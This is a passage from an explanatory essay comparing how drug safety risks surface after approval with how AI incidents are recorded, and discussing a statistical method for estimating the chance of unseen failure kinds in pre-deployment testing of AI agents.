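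Suspicions on the same lists can go unresolved for years. Of the 119 risks that companies only suspected at approval, 14 were confirmed and the other 105 were still on the lists eight years later. Ishiguro and colleagues point out that the Japanese guidelines have no criteria for removing a risk, so nobody can tell how many of the 105 were false alarms.

Newer American counts cover more drugs but do not record earlier warnings. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), followed all 560 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 and found that 23 per cent later needed a serious safety action. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) reports 69 per cent for 52 cancer drugs the FDA had approved early, but it also counts lesser label warnings. The share of drugs that prove harmful therefore depends heavily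 on what counts as harm, and ranges from under 2 per cent for withdrawals to more than half for any new warning.

### Whether the drug figures apply to AI

Nobody can yet make similar counts for AI. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that, unlike other high-risk industries, AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses. Governments and databases also differ on whether to count an event as an incident if it could have caused harm but did not. The public databases rely mainly on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they too start from visible failures.

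One of those databases began with a claim much like Kroll and colleagues'. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, wrote that companies "repeatedly make the same mistakes" because they have no shared memory of AI failures. Researchers could test this by checking how many new incidents resemble one already in the database. They would need a strict definition of resemblance, because as the database grows, almost any new incident will look a little like an old one.

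No known study checks a set of AI incidents for earlier warnings. The closest may be a 2025 paper by Rao and colleagues, which Sidhu and colleagues cite for identifying gaps between the risks developers assume and the harms that occur. Such a gap would show that developers missed a risk, but not whether anyone had warned them about it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and system documents for investigators. Those records could also show what a company knew before an incident.

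AI products spread so quickly that the drug figures on delay are a poor guide for AI. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after launch. If AI developers took six years to respond to a first report, as drug regulators typically did, they would have replaced their models several times by then.

Rapid growth can also reveal a rare harm sooner. If a product harms one user in *N*, about 3*N* people must use it before there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one has been harmed. For a harm that affects one in 100,000, that is 300,000 people. A drug with 10,000 new patients a year would take 30 years to reach that many, while a popular chatbot could do so in a day. But by the time 100 million people had used the chatbot, it would have harmed about 1,000 of them, and somebody would still have to recognise the cause. Having more users also doesn't speed up the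 discovery of a harm that takes 20 years to appear, as asbestos cancers do.

The drug figures may apply fairly well to drugs designed by AI models, because these drugs still have to pass clinical trials and doctors can report their side effects in the usual way. If AI helped companies launch ten times as many drugs and the same share proved harmful, regulators would have ten times as many harmful drugs to find. The figures are a worse guide to AI-designed products that need little testing before sale, because nobody would have drawn up a list of suspected risks.

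Developers can at least estimate how likely they are to see a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that biologists use for undiscovered species. Suppose a developer tests an AI agent in 1,000 sessions, and 40 of them contain a kind of failure that appears in no other session. Each of those 40 would have shown a new kind of failure to someone who had seen only the other 999. The chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure is therefore about 4 per cent.

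A developer who keeps checking this estimate and stops testing when it looks low enough will sometimes stop too soon, because the estimate can be low by chance. Li and colleagues devised an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI model had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 test sessions to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10 per cent.

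The method measures failures that testers have not seen, some of which people may already have predicted. It also assumes that the test sessions resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and it treats a trivial new failure the same as a disastrous one. For very rare disasters, it would need an enormous number of tests. A developer would need about three million sessions without a new failure to show that the chance of one was below one in a million.
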